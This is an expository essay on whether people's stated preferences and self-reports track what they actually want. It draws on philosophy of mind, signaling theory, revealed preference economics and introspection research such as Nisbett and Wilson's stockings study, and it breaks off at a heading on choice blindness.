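# Do people's stated goals, self-reports and emotional expressions show what they want?

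## What it means for a statement to track a preference

People find out what others want largely by asking them, listening to them and watching them. This evidence is useful but not fully reliable, because people sometimes say they want one thing and do another, or look angry and insist that nothing is wrong. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and biologists have studied how far such statements and expressions depend on what the person wants, and how far people produce them for their effect on others.

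An ordinary case contains most of the difficulties. A man tells his friends that he wants to write a novel. Ten years later he still says so, and he has written nothing. An observer could explain this in at least seven ways:

- He lies. He knows that he has no wish to write a novel, and he says otherwise because people think well of writers.
- He deceives himself. He sincerely believes that he wants to write one, and he believes it because the belief serves him.
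- He lacks insight. Nothing pushes him towards the mistake; he has guessed wrong about himself, as people do about whether they would enjoy living abroad.
- He gives in to distraction. He wants to write, thinks he should be writing, and watches television (philosophers call this weakness of will).
- He is prevented. He has two jobs and a sick parent, and no free evening.
- He has changed his mind. He wanted it at twenty-five, and the sentence has outlived the wish.
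- He wants to have written a novel, and does not want to write one.

Many people are like this man. In a British poll by the research firm YouGov, *Bookish Britain* (2015), 60% of people said they would like to be an author, more than for any other job, which YouGov attributed to an "aura of prestige". In YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), 66% of American adults said they never write fiction and another 18% said they rarely do. The two polls put different questions to different people, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Sheldon (2021), in *Half of Americans Think They've Got a Good Idea for a Novel*, reports a survey for the bookseller ThriftBooks that asked the same 2,000 Americans about both their ideas and their writing. More than half thought they had a good idea for a novel, but only 15% had started one and 8% had finished.

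In *Over half of Americans think their life story is interesting enough* (Temple, 2021), 40% of those who gave up said they could not think of an ending, 36% said they got bored with the story or the characters, and 33% said they did not have enough time. Lack of time fits the man whose circumstances prevent him from writing. Boredom fits the man who liked the idea of a novel better than the work. But these reasons are also self-reports, and lack of time is a more flattering reason than most. The 8% figure may also be too high, since it would mean that about twenty million American adults have finished a novel.

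### Tracking

A stated preference is what a person says they want, would choose or intend to do, such as "I want to write a novel." It is also a self-report, a statement about one's own mental state, which can describe motives and feelings as well as wishes. Economists often prefer to look at what people choose, which they call revealed preference. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines someone who holds forth on composers and concertos while his Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. Stafford points out that choices also depend on what a person's circumstances allow, so they do not always show what they want. He retells an old joke in which a man passing a showroom says he would really like one of the sports cars, and his friend, an economist, tells him that he would not, since he has not bought one.

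It is better to ask what the man's words depend on than to simply read either his words or his ten idle years as his wish. A report tracks a preference if the report would have been different had the preference been different. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988) to define knowledge. On his account, a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. In one case he discusses, a driver called Henry passes through a region full of papier-mâché barns and happens to look at a real one. Henry correctly believes that he sees a barn, but he does not know it, because he would have believed the same thing in front of a fake.

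Both conditions for a belief about a barn also apply to a statement about a wish. The man's statement that he wants to write a novel tracks his wish if he would not say it without the wish and would say it with the wish. Barrington (2020) explains Nozick's conditions in terms of possible worlds close to the actual one, so the right comparison is with the same man, among the same friends at the same parties, but without the wish. What he would say if he had grown up without books is irrelevant.

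This test gives different results for the seven explanations. The liar and the self-deceiver would both say the sentence even without the wish, so neither report tracks it, although only the liar knows this. A man who lacks insight reports a guess about himself, which may be loosely related to his wish or not related at all. The distracted man and the prevented man may both be reporting a real wish accurately. If so, the ten years are evidence of weak willpower or difficult circumstances, not of an inaccurate report. The man who changed his mind made a report that tracked his wish at the time but no longer does.

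The man who wants to have written a novel is harder to classify. His report may track a real preference, but not the one his friends take it to express. A reader of Scott Alexander's *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009) similarly said that he wanted his homework to have been done but did not want to experience doing it. The essayist Paul Graham, in a passage that visakanv quotes in *the prestige trap*, blames prestige, which he says leads people to work "not on what you like, but what you'd like to like", and gives novel-writing as his example. Still, people who dislike the work may do it anyway. *I Hate to Write, but I Love Having Written* traces the remark "Don't like to write, but like having written", often attributed to Dorothy Parker, to a letter by the novelist Frank Norris, who mentions in the same letter that he has written five novels and forty short stories in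 three years.

### Signals and mere signals

After ten years, the man's friends may still be able to learn something from what he says about the novel, even if they rightly conclude that he talks about it only to impress people.

Biologists have worked hardest at defining a signal. Billings and Blumstein (2019) collect several definitions, including one from John Maynard Smith and David Harper, who define a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the receivers' response has also evolved. Human conversation needs a looser definition, because people also learn and plan. Here, a signal is an act or trait that exists at least partly because of its effect on observers. If the man brings up his novel at parties because it makes him interesting, the remark is a signal. A cue is something observers can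 learn from although it does not exist for that purpose, such as the dust on his typewriter.

Neither definition settles whether the observer ends up with a true belief. In *Some noise on signaling*, the philosopher Amanda Askell (2017) treats accuracy and motive as separate questions. She gives the example of a child who eats bread off the floor. A hungry child may do this to show her parents that she is hungry, which Askell calls honest signaling. A child who is not hungry may do the same in the hope of getting sweets, which is deceptive. A child may also eat the bread without thinking of her parents at all. If they then conclude that she is hungry, they may be right, or they may be wrong because she was only curious about the taste.

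A statement can be accurate without tracking a preference. If the hungry child would have put on the same show after a full meal, her parents are right about her only by luck, like Henry with his barn. But many signals do track preferences, even when they are meant to get a result. A guest may say he is cold only to get his host to close the window, but he says it because he wants the window closed, and he would have kept quiet if he had been warm. Requests, restaurant orders and marriage proposals all work this way, and it would be odd to discount them because the speaker wanted a result.

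A motive can also explain only part of what someone does. Askell imagines giving 10% of her income to charity when she would give 8% if she gained nothing personally from others knowing about it. Her giving is partly a signal, but she would do most of it without the personal reward. Similarly, the would-be novelist might mention his book half as often without an audience, but still want to write it just as much.

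Calling a statement "merely a signal" is a much stronger claim, because it means the person would have made the statement whatever they wanted. Swift (2009), in *Akrasia as Revealed Preference*, comes close to this claim. He wonders whether people who complain of weak willpower are advertising preferences they do not have, and says that anyone who is not doing what he claims to want is lying, "definitely to others, and likely to yourself". *Preference inversion* argues more carefully that some reported preferences are better understood as a political strategy and a response to coercion than as honest reports. That is surely true of some, since a person whose family would disown him for the wrong answer will give the accepted one whatever he wants.

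Swift's argument is too hasty as a general rule, though. It does not account for the man with two jobs, who does not do what he says he wants to do but is not lying to anybody. Showing a motive is also not enough. The novelist's friends can show that he gains something by his claim whether or not it is true, but they also need to show that he would make it just as readily if it were false. Alexander offers some contrary evidence from his own case. He has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, which would be strange if he only wanted to impress others, though he concedes that he could be making this up to look good. A man who had fully convinced himself of a false claim might try such techniques too, so private effort is stronger evidence against plain lying than against self-deception.

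Henderson complains in *There's nothing wrong with signaling* that people use "signaling" as if it referred only to empty gestures. LessWrong, a forum on reasoning, has an entry on signaling that quotes Alexander's definition: conveying information by an action that is "more likely or less costly" if the information is true. By that standard, a statement is not a signal if the speaker would be just as likely to make it, and find it just as easy to make, if it were false.

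### How much a claim is worth

Most statements track the truth to some degree but not perfectly, so an observer needs a measure of how strongly a claim and a preference go together. Askell uses the example "I'm hungry". How far a listener should believe it depends on how likely the speaker was to be hungry in the first place (less likely after a large meal) and how likely the speaker would be to say it if it were false. A listener should doubt a job applicant who swears that he knows a programming language thoroughly, because few people do and every applicant has a reason to say so.

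The likelihood ratio puts this into a number. It is how much more probable a statement is if the person has the preference than if they lack it. Suppose that 30% of people wish to write a novel, that 90% of those who have the wish would claim it, and that 60% of those who lack it would claim it too, because it sounds well. The ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5. Out of 100 people, 30 have the wish and 27 of them claim it; 70 lack it and 42 of them claim it. That makes 69 claimants, of whom 27 are telling the truth:

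P(wish, given the claim) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

Hearing the claim raises the probability from 30% to about 39%, so the claim is weak evidence of the wish even though most people who make it do not have the wish. If 90% of both groups would make the claim, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 30%. Only then would the claim be merely a signal in the strong sense, at least as far as an observer could tell.

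When a claim is easy to make and flattering, a listener learns more from the people who don't make it than from those who do. In this example, only 31 of the 100 people don't claim the wish, and 3 of them have it. A listener who knows that a person had every chance to claim the wish and didn't should therefore lower the estimated probability that the person has it from 30% to about 10%.

The ratio describes a population, but whether a person's statement tracks a wish depends on what that person would have said without it. In a simple model that connects the two, 60% of people would make the claim with or without the wish, 30% would make it only if they had the wish, and 10% would never make it. These proportions are the same among people who have the wish and people who don't. The model reproduces the 90% and the 60%. Of the 27 truthful claimants, 18 would have made the claim anyway, so their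 reports are true but do not track the wish. Only 9 of the 69 claims depend on the wish, and all of the listener's evidence comes from those 9.

This also explains why ten years of repetition should impress the man's friends so little. If he would make the claim whether or not it was true, he will make it every year, and in the model above the tenth claim adds nothing to the first. If the claims were independent, each with a ratio of 1.5, ten of them would multiply to a ratio of about 58 and raise the probability from 30% to 96%.

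To do this calculation for a real person, an observer would first have to know what counts as the preference. "Preference" has more than one meaning, and a report can match a preference in one sense but not in another, as with the man who wants to have written a novel. The 90% and 60% are also invented. Real figures depend on how well people know what they want, how often they do what they say they will do, and what they stand to gain by saying it. Another question is what the friends can conclude from only the man's words, his behavior over the ten years, and his expression when someone asks about chapter one.

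## Three things the word "preference" can mean

The novelist's friends might say that he prefers television to writing, and he might tell them that they are wrong. Both could be right, because "prefer" has at least three senses:

- A pattern in choices. He prefers television if he watches it on evenings when he could write.
- A mental state that causes choices. He prefers television if something in his mind, together with what he believes about his options, makes him switch it on.
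- A judgement about what is better. He prefers writing if he thinks an evening of writing is better than an evening of television.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen complained that his colleagues give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect the person's interests, represent his welfare, sum up his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asks (reprinted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He thought that a person with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool".

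### Patterns in choices

The idea that preferences are patterns in choices goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who published a new theory of consumer behaviour in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by supposing that each person ranks the available options. They gave each option a number, called its "utility", which was higher for options the person ranked higher. Nobody could observe the ranking or measure the utility. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson thought this left economics on shaky foundations and wanted to derive the same results about demand from observable choices alone.

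Economists now call his main assumption the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase directly reveals a preference for the bundle she bought. The axiom is that none of her other purchases reveals the opposite preference. The textbook chapter *Revealed Preference* states it for two goods.

Take a shopper who buys only apples and pears, and let (1, 4) stand for 1 apple and 4 pears. Prices change between Monday and Tuesday:

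| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Cost of (1, 4) | Cost of (4, 1) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 9 | 6 | (1, 4) |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | (4, 1) |

Each day she pays 9 for one bundle when the other would have cost 6. Monday's purchase reveals that she prefers (1, 4) to (4, 1), and Tuesday's reveals the reverse.

She can't be indifferent between them if she always prefers more fruit to less. On Monday she had 9 to spend and could have bought (7, 1), which is (4, 1) with three extra apples. She bought (1, 4) instead, so (1, 4) ranks at least as high as (7, 1), and therefore higher than (4, 1). On Tuesday she could have bought (1, 7) but bought (4, 1), so by the same reasoning (4, 1) ranks higher than (1, 4), and no single ranking fits both purchases.

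When choices do obey the axiom, economists can build a ranking from them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman sketches the proof in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Say that x ranks at least as high as y if the shopper is ever willing to pick x when y is also on offer. This ranks any two options, because she would pick at least one of them if offered only those two. Now suppose that x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, and offer her all three. If she is willing to pick z, the axiom requires that she also be willing to pick y, and if she is willing to pick y, that she also be willing to pick x. So she is willing to pick x in every case, which means that x ranks at least as high as z.

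The proof assumes she chooses from every pair and trio of options, which real shoppers never do. Later economists largely removed the need for this assumption. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger axiom, which also rules out longer circles of preference, yields everything the older theory implied about demand. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

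Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, calculated how far 38 consumers departed from this standard and found their behaviour very close to consistent. But consistency shows only that some ranking of the options fits their choices. A woman who buys exactly what her doctor orders could also pass the test, whatever she would like to eat. And a shopper whose income rises fast enough can hardly fail, because her earlier budgets could never have covered her later purchases.

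An economist can use these tools without believing that preferences are patterns in choices. Beck separates the research programme from the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence, and from the claim that a preference is only a pattern in choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find both claims in the work of the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for what they called "mindless economics".

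Even the claim about what preferences are applies only to economists' technical use of the word. As Beck points out, an economist who accepts the claim can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her own mind. The economist in the joke about the sports car used the technical sense in an everyday conversation.

### Manners and promises

Sen's dinner guest is the standard counterexample. At home he would take the largest apple. When his host offers a large, a medium and a small apple, he politely takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. He has picked medium over small and then small over medium, so his choices break the weak axiom, as the shopper's do. Dietrich and List, who retell the case, think calling him irrational would be a bad explanation, since he obviously cares about something besides size.

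Promises and duties can have the same effect as manners. Daniel Little, in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), quotes Sen's remark that choice may reflect "a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which the person's own welfare may be just one. Sen called it commitment when someone chooses an option he expects to be worse for himself than another he could have chosen. A nurse who works on Christmas Day because it is her turn has not shown that she likes working that day.

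A defender of revealed preference can accept all this, since she doesn't have to claim that choices show what people enjoy or what is good for them. She can also make the guest consistent by describing his options more fully. For example, he ranks a medium apple above a small one unless the medium one is the biggest on the plate.

But describing the options more fully can make any choices consistent. Hausman imagines Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different options, Jack's preferences are no longer circular. Similarly, the shopper's choices no longer contradict each other if pears count as a different fruit on days when they are expensive. The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to have a preference between them. This seems to give the right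 answers, since it makes sense to care about not grabbing the biggest apple, but much less sense to want pears more because their price has gone up. However, Broome's rule depends on a view about what people have reason to care about, which a record of choices doesn't provide.

Sen's case therefore does not refute the definition, but it shows how little we can infer from choices alone. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking his host's approval, or acting on an unusual ranking of apples in company. All three explanations fit what he did. Dietrich and List suggest that if someone asked him for his reasons, his truthful answer would be different in each case.

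### Romeo's mistake

Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. His example is Romeo, who drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, when she has only taken a potion that simulates death. If choices defined preferences, Romeo's choice would mean that he preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which was in fact still possible.

Less dramatic mistakes have the same effect. A man who would love to write a good novel may go ten years without writing one because he wrongly thinks he has no talent, so his behavior reflects that belief as much as what he wants.

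Defenders of the theory could reply that Romeo did prefer death in economists' own technical sense, which Hausman labels "preference*", but Hausman answers that economists do not stick to that sense. When Donald Trump won the presidency, shares in private prisons rose sharply because Hillary Clinton had proposed shutting those prisons down. To explain this, an economist has to mention what investors believed and that they prefer higher returns, but investors cannot simply choose a higher return. Similarly, Darcy wants Elizabeth to accept his first proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*, but accepting is her choice, so no choice of his can reveal that preference. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant also argue, in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, that economic models cannot avoid including mental preferences alongside observed choices.

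This also affects the man who wants to have written a novel. Nobody offers him a finished novel without the work, so his choices never show that he would take it. Hausman argues that asking what he would choose if somebody did offer doesn't solve the problem, because hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than preferences. Nobody can watch King Charles decide whether the United States stays in NATO. Even if he had one button to keep it in and another to take it out, an observer could not predict which he would press without knowing what he thought the buttons did.

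Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, had already urged economists to abandon revealed preference because the notion is unclear. Koen Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, is less sure that beliefs matter so much in practice, because most applied work deals with situations in which beliefs stay fixed. He is surely right about groceries, since shoppers generally know what they are buying. But the statements that puzzle people's friends are more often about careers, marriages and novels, which people choose with much less idea of what they are getting.

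### Preferences as causes

Dietrich and List hold that choices are evidence of real mental states, which have the same standing in economics as electrons have in physics. Physicists infer electrons from the traces they leave. Dietrich and List argue that the best theories of decision-making explain choices by beliefs and preferences, and that in any normal science, including economics, people provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, unless they have separate reasons to doubt those theories. They conclude that economists should accept, at least provisionally, that preferences exist.

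They also warn against confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist who looked only at choices could have a theory about minds.

I find the pots and pans more convincing than the electrons.

Physicists' theories of the electron make extremely accurate predictions, whereas most axioms of the economists' theory appear to be false of real people, as Hausman admits. An economist who treats a utility function as a useful summary therefore has the kind of separate reason for doubt that the argument allows. But this is more a reason to doubt that people have complete and consistent rankings than to doubt that anything lies behind those rankings. In Dietrich and List's example, Franz goes to Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes there is none at his office. An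 economist can accept that explanation without believing that Franz has such a ranking of all drinks.

### Thoma's defence and Beck's answer

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts the point about beliefs but denies that it does much to undermine the theory. In her view, the critics have shown only that economists need mental states to describe the options. Romeo believed he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, so an economist should describe his options that way. His preference between them can still be just a pattern in what he chooses or would choose.

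For Beck, the description of an option should be consistent with what the person believes about it, and should include any feature that would change the person's choice if he believed it was present or absent. If Sam swallows a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado, the economist should record that he chose avocado.

Thoma also argues that the rival view has a problem, because people seldom form attitudes as detailed as economists' models require. Someone drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next morning because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to rank coffee on a quiet day, tea before a meeting, and so on for every circumstance that could affect her choice. But on the quiet morning she just wanted coffee. Thoma concludes that the preferences in economists' models are not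 the desires of everyday psychology.

Beck replies that a preference need not be conscious. Whatever makes her switch to tea before meetings is still part of her on quiet mornings, when nothing triggers it. An observer who saw her only on quiet mornings might conclude that she simply prefers coffee, which would fit every choice he had seen but would be wrong.

Beck's other reply concerns which features go into the description. An economist would presumably mention the wasabi and leave out the colour of the spoon because Sam cares about the first and not the second. If so, the economist is using information about Sam's preferences without calling it that. Thoma could answer that an economist can change one feature at a time and watch what Sam does, without any theory of what he cares about. That might be enough to predict his choices, but it would not explain why wasabi affects them.

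Hausman sees another problem with Thoma's proposal. Samuelson had turned to choices because economists could observe them, but if a chooser's beliefs define the options, nobody can observe the choice without knowing those beliefs. A bystander in the tomb can see Romeo drink the poison but not what he thinks he is giving up.

There is also a dispute about whether preferences can explain choices if they are defined by those choices. If "she prefers vegetarian food" means only that she chooses it, her preference cannot cause her to order the falafel. Vredenburgh (2019), in *Unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that a theory can explain without naming a cause, by showing that many separate facts fit a few patterns. This reasonably describes what an economist gains from a utility function, but it does not help much with predicting what would happen if something changed.

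Beck considers whether one choice could instead cause another. Suppose a woman picks coffee over tea, and would also pick a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If someone jogged her hand so that she picked up the tea, nobody would expect her to switch to the coin toss for tea, because whatever produced both choices would be unchanged.

The philosopher Francesco Guala gives an example that Beck also uses. Tony and Vince both give nothing towards the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony believes that nobody else will give, and he regrets that the fair will not take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Their choices are the same, but Tony's regret suggests that he would give if he expected others to. If preferences are mental states, this is easy to explain, because the wish that makes him regret the loss of the fair would also make him contribute. Someone who thinks preferences are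 only patterns could learn from experience that people who express regret often give later, but would have no obvious reason to expect this before seeing it happen.

Beck's argument is stronger when the aim is to understand a particular person. Beck agrees that the methods that grew out of Samuelson's work remain useful when economists combine them with other evidence.

### Felt desires and judgements

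Two kinds of preference are mental states that can lead to a choice. A felt desire draws a person's attention towards something or away from it, as hunger draws attention to food. A belief-like preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another. For example, a woman may judge it better to have a bad tooth out than to keep it, even if she feels no desire to go to the dentist. The third kind, a choice-based preference, depends only on what a person picks or would pick. Someone can desire an option for years, or judge it better, without choosing it.

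For Hausman, a preference is a "total comparative evaluation", a single ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. His example is Bonnie, who would like to go out with her friends but stays home because she promised to babysit. Most people would say that she preferred to go out but stayed home anyway. Economists would say that she preferred to stay home, because her promise helps determine her ranking. Her felt desire is to go out, but her judgement and her choice are both to stay home.

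Suppose instead that Bonnie goes out, thinking as she shuts the door that it would be better to stay. Hausman holds that whatever influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through preferences, which implies that she preferred to go out. But he also holds that preferences are, or at least imply, judgements about which option is better, and Bonnie judges that staying is better. He could say that she really judged it better to go at the moment she left, but then she would be wrong about her own judgement. An economist can treat such cases as exceptions, but someone asking whether people's words match their wants cannot, because these are the cases where words and conduct conflict. The cause of a choice therefore needs a different name from the judgement about which option is better.

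Judgements and felt desires also respond differently to information. Margaret, another of Hausman's characters, prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee ice cream until she reads in an article that strawberry ice cream has caused an E. coli outbreak. Her judgement about which to eat should change as soon as she believes the article, but her mouth may still water for strawberry.

These distinctions do not cover people's wishes about their own wishes, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. They also leave out the possibility that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them.

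### What a self-report reports

If a preference is a pattern in choices, the novelist's statement that he wants to write is either a prediction about what he will do with a free evening or another piece of behaviour. His prediction has no special authority, since his wife has seen the same evenings and may predict them better. Similarly, the Taylor Swift fan in Stafford's example could learn about his own listening from his Spotify account. If the statement is instead treated as behaviour, it shows at most that he would rather say it at a party than keep quiet.

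If a preference is a mental state that causes choices, a person who says what he wants is giving evidence about what causes his choices. He may be well placed to do so, but he can be sincere and mistaken, as a patient can be about what is making him ill. His choices are also evidence of his preferences, but they are not conclusive, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour.

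If a preference is a judgement, a sincere report comes close to stating it. A man who sincerely says that an evening of writing is better than an evening of television has normally reported what he judges. People can still lie about their judgements, choose their words badly or deceive themselves about what they think. But if the man watches television every evening for ten years, that does not prove his report false, because people do not always do what they judge to be best.

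His actual words are vaguer than that. Hausman points out that "Mary prefers to go dancing" is short for saying that she prefers dancing to something else. "I want to write a novel" also leaves out the alternative. The man may prefer writing a novel to never writing one, yet every night for ten years prefer watching television to writing a thousand words.

The same claim can be strong evidence of a preference in one sense and weaker evidence in another. Suppose that 30 people out of 100 judge writing better than watching television, and that 10 of those 30 are the only people who usually write when they have a free evening. Suppose also that 90% of the 30 say they want to write, whether or not they usually do, and that 10% of the other 70 say so too. Then 27 + 7 = 34 people say they want to write. Of these, 27 judge writing better (79%), but only 9 usually write (26%).

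The likelihood ratio for the judgement is 90 to 10, or 9. For the pattern in choices it is about 3.2, because 9 of the 10 people who write make the claim, but so do 25 of the 90 who don't. With these invented numbers, the man's friends should probably believe what he says he thinks of writing, but they probably shouldn't expect a manuscript.

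## How people know what they want

The novelist's friends have to work out what he wants from what he says and does, but he doesn't seem to need to. If someone asks whether he wants to write a novel, he answers at once, without going back over the last ten years, and most people would trust his answer more than a friend's guess. Philosophers disagree about what justifies this trust. They have four main accounts of what a person does in saying "I want this", and each implies a different way of being wrong. On these accounts, the person is observing an inner state, inferring it from evidence, expressing it, or making up their mind.

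### Four accounts of "I want this"

The most familiar account is the observation account, in which people look into their own minds and report what they find there. Descartes held an extreme version. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that having a mental state is enough to be aware of it, and that people cannot be mistaken about what they observe in themselves. In more modest versions, people can misperceive their wishes as they do other things, for example by overlooking a wish or mistaking boredom for hunger.

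But it is hard to say what this inner looking consists of. When a husband asks his wife if she wants to go to Portugal, she thinks about beaches and airfares, not about the contents of her mind. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker raised the deeper objection that if people perceived their wishes as they perceive trees, a rational, articulate woman could be blind to all her own wishes and have to learn about them by watching herself. He argued that this is impossible, because a rational woman who wants water and understands what wanting is already has all she needs to say that she wants it.

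Inner observation would also be limited to what is going on in a person's mind now or was going on a moment ago, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a common condition on introspection. You can't know by introspection alone that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk. A man who says at a party that he wants to write a novel probably feels no urge to write at that moment, so he must be relying on something else as well, such as memory.

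On the inference account, people learn what they want from evidence. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others. The psychologist Daryl Bem gave the example of a man who, when asked if he likes brown bread, says he guesses he does, because he is always eating it. Bem thought that people rely on such reasoning when their inner signs are weak or unclear. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people interpret themselves with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others, but with more evidence, including silent speech, mental images and bodily feelings. On this account, people are wrong about what they want when they draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence. For example, a woman who goes to the opera every month may conclude that she loves opera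 when she goes for the company.

But people often know what they want before they have done anything about it. A man lying awake in the dark can know that he wants a glass of water. On Ryle's and Bem's accounts, he has little evidence for this, because he hasn't acted on it. Carruthers can say that the man is interpreting his dry throat, or the words "glass of water" running through his head, but then has to explain why the man doesn't notice himself doing so.

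According to the expression account, people can say what they want without relying on evidence about themselves. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that when a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him words that replace the crying rather than describe it. A toddler who reaches for a biscuit could learn to say "I want it" in the same way. Dorit Bar-On developed this idea in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), arguing that the sentence expresses the wish as directly as reaching does, although it can also be true or false. On this view, the speaker's words don't rest on self-observation, so faulty observation can't make them wrong. She can still be insincere, or sincerely express a state she is not in, as when a nervous patient cries out before the dentist's drill has touched him.

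Comparing statements of desire to cries explains why nobody asks a toddler to prove that he wants a biscuit, but it explains much less about a woman who spends a month considering whether she wants a second child. When she answers, she appears to know something she didn't know before, and the comparison doesn't explain how she came to know it.

Richard Moran's account in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) fits her better. He argues that people normally answer questions about their own attitudes by making up their minds. The woman thinks about children, money and her age, and her conclusion that she wants another child is a commitment as well as a report. She is entitled to speak for herself because the matter is hers to settle. She can go wrong without misreading her own mind. She may have decided for bad reasons, or she may find that her conclusion has no influence on her and that she dreads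 what she has sincerely said she wants.

However, many wants don't depend on what a person judges to be good. A smoker can't discover whether he craves a cigarette by asking himself whether smoking is a good idea. Nor can anyone decide today what they wanted last year. Moran accepts that people sometimes have to learn about themselves as they would about a stranger. For example, a patient might accept her analyst's word that she is angry with a dead parent. He regards this as a kind of estrangement from oneself, but it may be quite common.

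These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "want" has several meanings. Moran's account works best for judgements about what is better and for desires a person endorses on reflection. The observation and expression accounts are more plausible for felt desires and urges, such as a craving for a cigarette. If a preference is a pattern in choices, the man in Bem's example has excellent evidence that he likes brown bread. The accounts also differ over why a report matches a wish. Someone who observes her own wish is reporting one she already had, but someone who makes up her mind may come to have the wish partly by saying so.

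### The stockings study

The most famous challenge to the idea that people know why they choose as they do is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, they showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

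In another of their studies, people memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to bring a particular answer to mind. Those who had seen a pair such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly everyone remembered nearly all the pairs, but people almost never gave the pairs as the reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

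Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked for their reasons, they use shared beliefs to judge what would be a plausible cause, rather than remembering how they chose. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the guests weren't people he strongly disliked. He may well be right, even though a stranger could have given the same explanation.

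If so, people should explain their own judgements no better than outsiders can. Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. They gave women a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor and varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant in four ways and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect them. The researchers then compared the women's reports with the details' actual effects and with the outsiders' guesses:

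| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of reports with actual effects | Correlation of reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients' problems | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women described the influences on their ratings of intelligence very accurately, but the outsiders did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other ratings, the women's reports were practically useless but still close to the outsiders' guesses. These results would fit if both groups relied on the same general beliefs, which happened to be right about intelligence.

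The evidence has weaknesses. Each correlation compares group averages for only five details, so it can't show whether any particular woman knew what had affected her. The stockings study has a similar problem. Some people who picked the pair on the right would have picked it wherever it lay, and nobody knows which ones. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accepted that people might report more accurately if they were told in advance to watch how they were thinking.

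Later critics argued over what counted as a mental process. The psychologist Peter White, quoted in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), complained that nobody had satisfactorily separated mental processes, which people supposedly cannot report, from the contents of the mind, which they can. He thought that further refining the comparison with outsiders would probably be "an empty methodological exercise".

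*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, makes a related objection to the way people have used the stockings study, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Suppose a shopper handles the stockings from left to right, and the last pair feels smoothest to her only because it is last. If she chooses it because it feels smoothest and says so, she describes her decision correctly, even though she doesn't know why it felt smoothest.

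This defence may be right about what introspection is, but it does not help much in practice. Predicting what the shopper will choose tomorrow, when the pairs are in a different order, requires knowing how position affects her choice, and she can't tell us that.

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that a person's knowledge of his own emotions, evaluations and plans is at least quantitatively better than an observer's. They questioned people's explanations for their choices, and did not claim that people don't know what they want. In *The limits of introspection*, Scott Alexander cites them as evidence for a broader suggestion, that people make up goals and preferences for themselves as they go along, just as they do for others. The stockings study can't support that much, because a woman can correctly report that she prefers the pair on the right and still be completely wrong about why.

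### Choice blindness

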